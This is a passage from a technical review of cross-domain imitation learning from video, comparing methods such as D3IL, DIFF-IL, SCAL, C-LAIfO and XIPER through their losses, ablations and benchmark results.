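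t-SNE distorts distances, so the width of a gap in these plots means little, and different settings can split one group or merge two. Separation between the two sets of random motion is still evidence that the features contain domain information, because without that information about half of each frame's nearest neighbours would come from the other domain. It doesn't show how many bits of domain information the features contain, or whether the reward discriminator uses them. The plot for DisentanGAIL is weaker evidence than the one for TPIL, since a feature that recorded only progress would also separate the expert from most random motion.

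D3IL's plot shows that the two sets of random motion overlap and that some of the points coincide with expert behaviour. Without the feature check, domain information was still visible. But features that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still differ in thousands of other dimensions. A new domain classifier on the frozen features, like the one Elazar and Goldberg trained, would be a better test for all three methods.

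Choi and colleagues also checked for lost information by training generators to draw images from TPIL's features. For a reacher filmed from a tilted camera, the generated images were badly broken, so the features lack much of what was in the original image. Some of the missing information may not matter, because computing a reward requires the distance to the goal, not the whole image.

The rewards are more directly relevant to imitation. In sample frames from the transfer to a three-link arm, the baseline gave a higher reward to an arm moving away from the goal than to one moving towards it. D3IL ranked the two correctly. Choi and colleagues suspect that such errors explain why the older methods improved on the reacher task at first and then gradually got worse.

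### How much each check contributes

The best evidence for reconstruction comes from Choi and colleagues' test of transfer from a three-link to a two-link reacher. They started with adversarial training alone and added the parts of D3IL one at a time. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Parts included | Score |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | −10.7 ± 0.5 |
| Plus reconstruction of images and features | −6.0 ± 0.7 |
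| Plus image cycle-consistency | −3.0 ± 0.1 |
| Plus similarity of average features | −2.8 ± 0.1 |
| Plus feature cycle-consistency | −2.6 ± 0.1 |

Reconstruction and the image cycle account for 7.7 of the 8.1 points gained. The consistency check on features adds only 0.2 in this table, although Choi and colleagues single it out as especially helpful. It might have contributed more if added earlier, because the other losses may have already provided some of the same benefit.

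Label shift, discussed earlier, helps explain why reconstruction matters so much. D3IL trains its encoders on equal amounts of expert and random motion from the source domain, but only random motion from the target. If the fingertip is on the dot in 60% of expert frames and 2% of random frames, as before, it is on the dot in 31% of source frames and 2% of target frames. A feature that records only whether the fingertip is on the dot then contains 0.13 bits about the domain. The adversarial loss therefore still penalises this feature, but keeping it helps reduce the reconstruction loss.

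In other tests, Choi and colleagues changed the colours of a pendulum, tilted the reacher's camera, locked two joints of a running robot and switched between kinds of pendulum. D3IL beat TPIL and DisentanGAIL in all of them. Choi and colleagues did not test a pendulum filmed from a new angle, where TPIL had failed. D3IL might do better there because its separate encoders could learn what "vertical" looks like in each view.

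The most ambitious experiment used a U-shaped maze. The expert was a simple point moving through it, and the learner was a four-legged ant that had to coordinate its legs as well as find the way. D3IL trained the ant to reach the goal in about a million steps. The other imitation methods failed, and so did ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, which is almost zero until the ant reaches the goal. An expert in the target domain would therefore have been hard to train.

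However, all the imitation methods also received a bonus when the ant reached the goal, so the ant did not learn from the videos alone. The result shows that D3IL's reward can guide exploration towards a goal that the environment also rewards. The bonus does not affect the comparison with TPIL and DisentanGAIL, which received it too.

D3IL can't supply behaviour that the demonstrations lack. Choi and colleagues tried to transfer from a task where a cart keeps an upright pole balanced to one where it must first swing a hanging pole up. Every method failed, because the pole was almost always upright in the demonstrations. D3IL succeeded in the other direction. It also requires setting nine loss weights. The weight for feature cycle-consistency ranged from 10 to 10,000 depending on the task, although Choi and colleagues found that bringing the losses to a similar scale was enough.

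### Aligning single frames and then sequences

Kim and colleagues argue that D3IL and its predecessors make alignment too difficult by matching features of four-frame sequences, because there are far more possible sequences than single frames. A walker and a cheetah (a simulated four-legged runner) may pass through comparable positions but move between them differently. In a t-SNE plot of four-frame features from earlier methods, the two agents' features did not align even when the agents had similar positions and speeds.

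DIFF-IL uses one encoder for both domains and reduces every frame to 32 numbers. A Wasserstein critic compares single-frame features from the two domains, and the encoder learns to close the gap between their average scores. A second critic does the same for sequences of four feature vectors. The encoder's alignment loss is

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb E[C_f(z_S)]-\mathbb E[C_f(z_T)]\big)+(1-\alpha)\big(\mathbb E[C_s(\mathbf z_S)]-\mathbb E[C_s(\mathbf z_T)]\big),$$

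where C_f is the frame critic, C_s the sequence critic, z one frame's features and **z** the features of four frames in a row. The critics have the opposite aim. Kim and colleagues tried α at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 worked best on every task they tested.

DisentanGAIL's estimates apply to single frames, so they miss clues that appear only in movement. The sequence critic addresses these clues. Kim and colleagues name speed and step size as examples of what it should remove, but in a running task speed is also the measure of success. The critic compares all source recordings, including the expert's, with all target recordings, including those of a learner that can't yet run. It therefore also penalises features that record useful differences in speed, and the label shift returns at the level of sequences.

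Two decoders, one per domain, counter this loss of information by reconstructing their domain's frames from the 32 numbers. Because each decoder serves only one domain, it can learn that domain's background and body, so the features need not store them. Okumura and colleagues achieved something similar by giving the domain label to a single decoder. DIFF-IL also has a feature consistency check like D3IL's. It decodes a frame's features with the other domain's decoder, encodes the resulting image and requires the features to stay the same.

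DIFF-IL continues to train its encoder while the policy improves, so the encoder's training data includes the learner's later behaviour. As in D3IL, the policy itself receives the agent's true state.

To check the alignment, Kim and colleagues took frames from the trained learner and, for each, found the expert frame with the closest features. The pairs matched well in their examples, with a pole at a certain angle matching a pole at the same angle, and a cheetah some distance along the track matching a walker at a similar distance. This check avoids the distortions of t-SNE by using the features directly, but it covers only a few frames per task.

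Their ablation also supports using single frames. It tested two transfers, from walker to cheetah and from a fixed pendulum to a cart that swings up a pole. A version that aligned and labelled only sequences failed to adapt. Removing only the sequence critic, or only the time labels described next, gave intermediate results.

### Paying more for later frames

In running tasks, the expert's recordings hardly overlap with random motion. A discriminator trained to tell them apart can give the maximum score to anything that differs slightly from random, so the learner scores as high for its first steps as for a full run. Choi and colleagues replaced this discriminator with a new one. Kim and colleagues keep the original but add a second score that depends on time.

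An expert frame at step t of an episode with H steps receives the time label

$$y_t=\tfrac12\Big(\frac tH+1\Big),$$

which rises from 0.5 to 1. Random source frames receive 0. A network F_f learns to predict this label from a single frame's features, using source recordings only. Another network, F_s, predicts whether a four-frame sequence comes from the expert. The reward is

$$r=-\log(1-F_s F_f).$$

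If F_s is 0.95 throughout and F_f predicts the labels exactly, the reward grows as follows.

| Matching point in the expert's episode | Time label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Halfway | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1.00 | 3.00 |

None of the earlier methods had a label for task progress, but time labels now provide an approximate one in the source domain. Generalized label shift requires such a label, so in principle one could also use the time labels to align features only between frames at a similar stage of the task. Kim and colleagues use them only for the reward.

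DIFF-IL also reduces a problem in TPIL, where all the learner's frames are labelled "non-expert" in the reward loss, even when the learner succeeds. Kim and colleagues train F_s with a weight of 10 on source recordings and 0.001 on target recordings. F_s therefore learns almost entirely from the expert's domain, like Ganin and Lempitsky's label predictor, and is less likely to classify a successful learner as a non-expert.

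Time labels assume that a later frame is closer to the goal. This suits the running tasks because Kim and colleagues film them with a fixed, distant camera, so the agent's position in the picture shows how far it has run. If the camera followed the agent, the same leg positions would repeat every stride, and F_f would predict roughly 0.75 for all of them.

When the task is to hold a position, similar frames get different time labels, and the best prediction is the average of those labels. Suppose an expert swings up a pole in 100 of 1,000 steps and then keeps it upright. The upright frames look alike but have labels from 0.55 to 1, so the best prediction for them is 0.775, compared with an average of 0.525 during the swing. Upright frames still earn a higher reward, but by less than the range of labels suggests. Kim and colleagues observed this averaging on such tasks, where F_f did not reach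 1 after the learner had achieved the goal. If the pole starts upright and stays there, all frames get the same label on average, so time labels add no information but do no harm.

The labels could be misleading in a task whose last frame resembles an early one, such as putting a cup on a shelf and returning the arm to its starting position. The starting position would receive both some of the lowest labels and some of the highest. An expert who pauses halfway causes a similar problem, because the labels keep rising while nothing happens.

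A slow expert also limits the learner. The hopper covers little ground in its demonstrations, so when a cheetah learned from it, F_f approached 1 about halfway through the cheetah's episode, and the reward per step could hardly increase after that. Kim and colleagues give this as the reason learners with a hopper expert stayed below expert level.

### Fourteen transfers

Kim and colleagues compared DIFF-IL with D3IL, DisentanGAIL and TPIL on 14 transfers. They ran each method with five seeds and reported the average return over the last ten episodes of training, where higher is better. Scores on the running tasks depend only on forward speed.

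| Transfer | DIFF-IL | D3IL | DisentanGAIL | TPIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single to double pendulum | 9,358 | 9,300 | 479 | 175 |
| Double to single pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 27 | 11 |
| Three-link to two-link reacher | −3.33 | −3.16 | −6.43 | −9.71 |
| Two-link to three-link reacher | −2.27 | −3.99 | −10.05 | −10.09 |
| Fixed pendulum to cart-pole swing-up | 740 | 529 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Fixed pendulum to acrobot | 128 | 63 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
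| Cart-pole swing-up to fixed pendulum | 804 | 647 | 6.0 | 86 |
| Cart-pole swing-up to acrobot | 65 | 54 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Cheetah to walker | 2.84 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cheetah to hopper | 1.14 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Walker to cheetah | 4.54 | 2.78 | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| Walker to hopper | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopper to walker | 2.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopper to cheetah | 2.32 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

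D3IL has the better average only on the reacher transfer from three links to two, and it ties with DIFF-IL on the transfer from a double pendulum to a single one. Its lead of 0.17 on the reacher is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.8 for both methods. DIFF-IL's leads on the single-to-double pendulum and cart-pole-to-acrobot transfers are also well within the variation between runs. The acrobot, a two-link pole with a motor only at the middle joint, is hard for every method. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on its true reward averaged only 45 after 10 million steps.

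The gap is much clearer on the running tasks. D3IL worked to some extent when the walker was the expert but scored close to zero in most other cases, while DIFF-IL learned to move forward in all six cases. Single-frame alignment and time labels should help most on these tasks, because the bodies move differently and later frames show more progress.

Tuning may account for part of DIFF-IL's lead. Kim and colleagues chose two of its loss weights separately for each task. The critics' weight ranged from 0.02 to 50, and the weight on the encoder's alignment loss from 0.01 to 10. They suggest strengthening the alignment if the two domains' features barely overlap, and weakening it if the learner's features match the expert's too closely. Too much alignment carries the same risk as in TPIL. On the transfer from two links to three, a large weight lowered performance, which they think happened because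 the features lost information needed to recognise expert behaviour.

### Why DisentanGAIL scores so low here

DisentanGAIL came fairly close to the expert on Reacher and Inverted Pendulum in its own paper, but here it scored near zero on most transfers. It even scored lower than TPIL on the transfer from walker to cheetah, though its explicit limits on domain information might be expected to help there.

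Part of the explanation is that the tasks are harder. Choi and colleagues use pendulum episodes of 1,000 steps instead of 50, and an episode continues after the pole has fallen. In their reacher tasks, the dot appears at any of 16 positions instead of always in the same place. When the dot is fixed, the arm's position alone shows whether the behaviour is good, but with 16 possible positions the features have to record where the arm is relative to the dot. Kim and colleagues keep these conditions.

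Longer episodes also increase the label shift. Suppose an untrained learner drops the pole after 25 steps and the expert never does. In a 50-step episode, the pole is upright in half of the learner's frames, and a feature that records only whether it is upright contains 0.31 bits of information about the domain. In a 1,000-step episode, the pole is upright in 2.5% of the learner's frames, and the same feature contains 0.92 bits. A loss that penalises domain information then penalises encoding the pole's position almost as much as encoding the background.

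The random recordings may also become less useful. In long episodes they would mostly show fallen poles, so the encoder would learn little from DisentanGAIL's strict limit on prior data about how upright poles differ between domains. Kim and colleagues shorten the random episodes for these tasks to 50 steps, which should reduce this problem.

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by returning to the easier conditions, with 50-step pendulum episodes, a single dot and Cetin and Celiktutan's training procedure. TPIL and DisentanGAIL both performed well over five seeds, so their failure on the harder versions is unlikely to be due to a basic coding error. Kim and colleagues also built their software on Cetin and Celiktutan's, and gave TPIL the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the other methods to make the comparison fairer.

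Larger differences between bodies add to the difficulty because they weaken the assumption about random behaviour that DisentanGAIL's strict limit relies on. Two arms with different numbers of links may roughly satisfy it, but a walker, a hopper and a cheetah fall over in different ways and cover different distances as they fall. The limit could then remove information about forward movement as well as about the body.

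The scoring method also matters. Kim and colleagues average the last ten episodes, whereas Cetin and Celiktutan report the best score so far, which would hide a decline like the one Choi and colleagues saw in the older methods on the reacher tasks.

Finally, researchers with a competing method reported both sets of low scores, and it is unclear how much effort they put into tuning the baselines for the new tasks. Scores for the same method can also differ between papers. For D3IL on the transfer from three links to two, Choi and colleagues reported −2.6 ± 0.1, and Kim and colleagues obtained −3.16 ± 0.73. D3IL and DIFF-IL often lead DisentanGAIL on these tasks by far more than this difference, so the conclusion that they do much better still holds, but the exact size of their lead is uncertain.

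## Alternatives: matching within states, image augmentation and video prediction

Domain classifiers, critics and limits on mutual information can penalise a feature that records progress if one domain shows more progress than the other. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (Liu and Cao, 2025) avoids this penalty by comparing only frames that show the same state, such as a car at the same point on a track and at the same speed.

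### Matching features within a state

Their method, SCAL, trains a driving policy for a car whose surroundings look different in the two domains. With x for the state and z for the features of the image, it asks the encoder to make p_S(z|x) equal to p_T(z|x) for every x. This is the condition of generalized label shift with the full state in place of the label. The alignment loss L measures how far the features are from meeting it:

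$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(z|x)\,\|\,p_T(z|x)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states that the policy visits in the source domain. Let J_S and J_T be the policy's average disagreement with the expert's actions in each domain. Liu and Cao prove that

$$J_T\ \le\ J_S+\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(L+\sigma)}.$$

Here α is the largest possible disagreement, γ is the discount factor, and σ is the divergence between the raw images that the two domains produce in the same state. The proof bounds the difference between J_S and J_T by the divergence between what happens in the two domains. It splits that divergence into σ, which comes from the images, and a part that comes from the car's path. The path can differ between domains only because different features lead to different actions. Each step adds its share of L, and the discounted sum produces the factor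 γ/(1−γ).

The weak point is σ, which training cannot reduce. If no image from one domain could occur in the other, as with a grey and a dark background, σ is infinite and the bound is empty. Liu and Cao argue that normalising the images keeps σ small, but their calculation assumes that an image is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. The term also seems avoidable. The policy uses the image only through z, so the same proof works with z in place of the image and gives

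$$J_T\ \le\ J_S+\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{2L}{1-\gamma}}.$$

This version is not in their paper, but it agrees with their separate lemma that perfect alignment makes J_T equal to J_S. It is still loose, because with γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1α requires an L of 0.00005 nats.

SCAL estimates L by training a domain classifier Q on pairs of features and states. When Q is optimal, Q/(1−Q) equals p_S(z, x)/p_T(z, x), and multiplying this ratio by p_T(x)/p_S(x) cancels the difference in how often each state occurs in the two domains. In the twelve-frame example, a goal frame is four times as common for the expert as for the learner, so the ratio is 4 and the correction is 1/4. The logarithm of their product is zero, so the goal feature is not penalized.

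The correction matters only for measuring L, because the term it adds to the loss depends on x alone and the encoder cannot change it. Giving the classifier the state protects the goal feature during training, because the goal's presence in z then adds no information about the domain.

Liu and Cao tested SCAL in a racing simulator that extends the driving simulator CARLA, on tracks with the same shape but very different scenery. Among 20 policies with almost no error in their source domains, the estimate of L correlated strongly with performance in the target domain. When they varied the number of target images from 128 to 2,048, SCAL still performed well with only 256. Across three ways of collecting the target images, its longest drives without a collision were about as long as, or longer than, those of a policy trained in the target domain with access to an expert.

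In their last test, a slow controller collected the target images while the expert raced at high speed, so the two sets of recordings covered very different states. The policy still learned to race in the target domain. Matching features without conditioning on the state should do the most damage in this situation, but none of the three experiments tests it, so they don't show how much the conditioning contributed.

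SCAL trains the policy directly with DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reaches, so it does not infer a reward. It also needs the true state for every image in both domains. These states are available in a simulator but not in a video of another person's arm, and two different bodies may have no state in common. Where states are available, SCAL's classifier could in principle replace the one in TPIL.

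### Changing the learner's own images

C-LAIfO, which Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2025) propose in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, has no domain classifier. It takes short sequences of the learner's frames and makes two randomly altered copies of each, for example one brighter and one darker. A contrastive loss then trains the encoder to recognise which copies belong together:

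$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\eta)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\eta)}.$$

The features z_i and z_j come from two copies of the same sequence, sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, η is a constant, and the sum runs over all other copies in the batch. The fingertip's position helps to pair the two copies because it is the same in both and differs between sequences, whereas brightness doesn't help because it differs between the copies. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two copies' features. DisentanGAIL limits the information that z contains about the domain, whereas C-LAIfO maximises the information that survives the alterations.

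The encoder also learns from the critic, a network that predicts future reward from the features. The reward discriminator receives features of successive moments but doesn't train the encoder. Both encoder losses use only the learner's frames, so the expert's greater success cannot distort the features as it does in TPIL. The method also needs no prior data. But the encoder must process expert frames it never trained on, and this works only if the alterations resemble the real difference between the domains.

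In the ablations, the score depended heavily on that resemblance. When only the lighting differed, C-LAIfO scored 808 with random brightness changes, against 950 for the expert. It scored 113 with no image changes, and 97 with brightness, colour and geometric changes together. The low score of 97 may be partly due to the vertical flips that the 2024 version of the paper includes among the geometric changes, since training the encoder to pair an image with its upside-down copy would remove the difference between standing and lying. Blocking the critic's gradient reduced the score to 49.

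Giammarino and colleagues compared C-LAIfO with three other methods. "Light" is a difference in lighting, and "Full" is a larger visual difference for which they used colour changes. Scores are means and standard deviations over six runs.

| Method | Light | Full |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 ± 37 | 509 ± 235 |
| LAIfO with the same alterations | 65 ± 63 | 206 ± 210 |
| PatchAIL with the same alterations | 18 ± 6 | 122 ± 67 |
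| DisentanGAIL | 28 ± 9 | 31 ± 13 |

C-LAIfO extends LAIfO, and PatchAIL judges patches of the image directly. LAIfO and PatchAIL both received the alterations that suited the test, but Giammarino and colleagues do not mention giving them to DisentanGAIL. The comparison therefore partly measures the value of knowing in advance how the domains differ. The alterations alone were not enough, however, because LAIfO had them and scored 65.

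C-LAIfO augments images by changing their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, converting them to grey, blurring them, inverting their colours, flipping them, and taking resized crops. These operations can imitate different lighting or a repainted arm. They can't imitate a camera that has moved 40 degrees around the arm, because the new view shows surfaces that the old one hid, and they can't add a link to the arm. The theory has the same scope, since it assumes that the domains share their states, actions and dynamics, and that a common part of each observation contains everything the task needs. If the features keep only that part and the true reward depends only on states, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between their distributions of feature transitions, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

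In another test, a simulated hand learned from a sparse task reward plus the reward inferred from video. With a change in colour, C-LAIfO scored 160 on opening a door and 178 on hammering, while LAIfO scored 96 and 103. The difference between them on turning a pen was within the variation between runs.

### Predicting the expert's next frame

Yang and colleagues also do without a reward discriminator. Their method, XIPER, trains a video model on the expert's recordings to predict each frame from up to 16 earlier ones. A second network, T, redraws the learner's frames in the style of the expert's domain. The reward is the log-likelihood of the learner's latest frame under the video model, after translation:

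$$r_t=\ln p_\theta\big(T(o_t)\,|\,T(o_{t-k}),\dots,T(o_{t-1})\big).$$

Suppose that, given the last few frames, the model assigns probability 0.6 to the fingertip moving towards the dot, 0.3 to it staying still and 0.1 to it moving away. The learner then earns a reward of −0.5, −1.2 or −2.3, respectively. This method doesn't train a network to tell expert from learner, so no network can learn to use the camera as a shortcut. But if T translates badly, the model gives every frame a low probability, and the reward may again carry little information about the task.

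XIPER trains T on the random recordings from both domains. This training does involve an adversary, a critic that compares translated frames with real ones, but XIPER freezes T before the policy starts to learn. Matching random recordings relies on the same assumption as DisentanGAIL's second limit, and, like D3IL's encoders, T must extrapolate to skilled behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that translated expert frames stayed fairly close to real expert frames on a running task. Less accurate translators sometimes did no harm on locomotion tasks, but even a modest loss of accuracy made learning collapse on a pole-balancing task.

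A likelihood also rewards the learner for being predictable, even when it makes no progress. XIPER adds a bonus for exploring situations that its model of the environment predicts poorly. Without the bonus, results improved on some tasks but became much worse on others, such as running.

The experiments cover eight tasks in which the agent's colour changes and three in which its body is thicker. The policy receives only images. XIPER had the best score on most tasks, averaged over three runs. A version of TPIL with the same modern reinforcement learning algorithm performed poorly and stopped improving early. Another baseline used the translator to convert the expert's videos into the learner's domain and combined it with an adversarial discriminator. It also did badly, which suggests that the predictive reward contributed something beyond the translation. The baselines did not include DisentanGAIL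 or D3IL.

The colour changes are a mild test, since a video model with no translation performed reasonably well on them, though it failed on the thicker bodies. No task changes the camera angle. Yang and colleagues also used simulated expert videos to compute rewards for recordings of a real robot arm. These rewards followed the true ones closely, but the researchers did not train a policy on them.

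### More evidence from the target domain

Sometimes the learner's body cannot do what the expert did, and no encoder can remove that difference. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to the parts of a demonstration where this happens. The method trains a network to reconstruct the learner's own movements from one state to the next. If the network reconstructs an expert's movement badly, that movement counts for less in the discriminator's loss. The weight measures how familiar a movement is to the learner, so early in training it also excludes movements that the learner could make but hasn't yet tried. The method therefore loosens the threshold over time.

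In one test, a simulated point had to learn to reach a goal from demonstrations both within and above its speed limit. The weighting raised the success rate from 15% to 90% over 20 runs. When two of five demonstrated paths were feasible, the rate rose from 50% to 100%. The expert and learner used the same position coordinates, so the method would still have to be combined with one of the others to handle a change of camera.

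*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty cell in the table of four kinds of recording. Its method, AdaptDICE, needs at least one labelled expert trajectory from the target domain, plus unlabelled target trajectories of mixed quality. The unlabelled set contains 10 expert and 50 random trajectories in the standard Hopper experiment, and one expert and 100 random trajectories in most other tasks. All recordings consist of state vectors and actions, and the learner does not act in the environment during training.

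The discriminator therefore needs no source recordings, and the source data supplement the target data. AdaptDICE learns to map target states and actions to source ones so that a value function from the source domain remains consistent with the target reward. It then imitates the target recordings, weighting each action by a combination of source and target estimates. The table shows average scores over five runs.

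| Task | Source weights only | Target weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,039 | 2,534 | 2,290 |
| Ant | 1,048 | 3,922 | 3,673 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 | −2 | 4,171 |
| Lifting a block | 4.3 | 11.9 | 38.5 |
| Opening a door | 60 | 58 | 140 |
| Wiping a table | 2.9 | 13.9 | 19.7 |

On Hopper and Ant, using the target recordings alone worked better than adding the source recordings. On HalfCheetah and the first two arm tasks, transfer helped a lot, although the HalfCheetah scores varied widely between runs. Using five labelled target expert trajectories instead of one also raised the HalfCheetah score, to 9,296. Chu and colleagues' method is therefore a good option when someone can demonstrate the task once on the learner's own body.

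### Rewards from pretrained models

A newer approach trains one reward model on recordings of many robots and gives it the task in words, so the learner needs no demonstration of its task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model, which processes images and text, on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. The training doesn't explicitly remove domain information from the features, so the model has to learn to ignore differences in bodies and cameras by seeing many of them.

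Robometer's progress labels, like those of Kim and colleagues, rise steadily with time in a successful video. Such labels can't score a failed attempt, so the model also learns to pick the better of two videos. Liang and colleagues tested it on new recordings from six bodies, three of them absent from the training data, and measured how well its rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, progress labels alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons gave 0.54, and adding failed attempts gave 0.64. A smaller network without pretraining scored 0.01 on the same data.

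On a real arm, Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With rewards from *RoboReward* (2026), an earlier general model, the rate reached 55%. These results don't show how either model compares with TPIL or DisentanGAIL, because the rewards were compared only with those from other general models. The domain still matters even with broad training data. According to *TOPReward* (2026), RoboReward's own evaluation found clear gaps in performance between robot bodies and between camera views.
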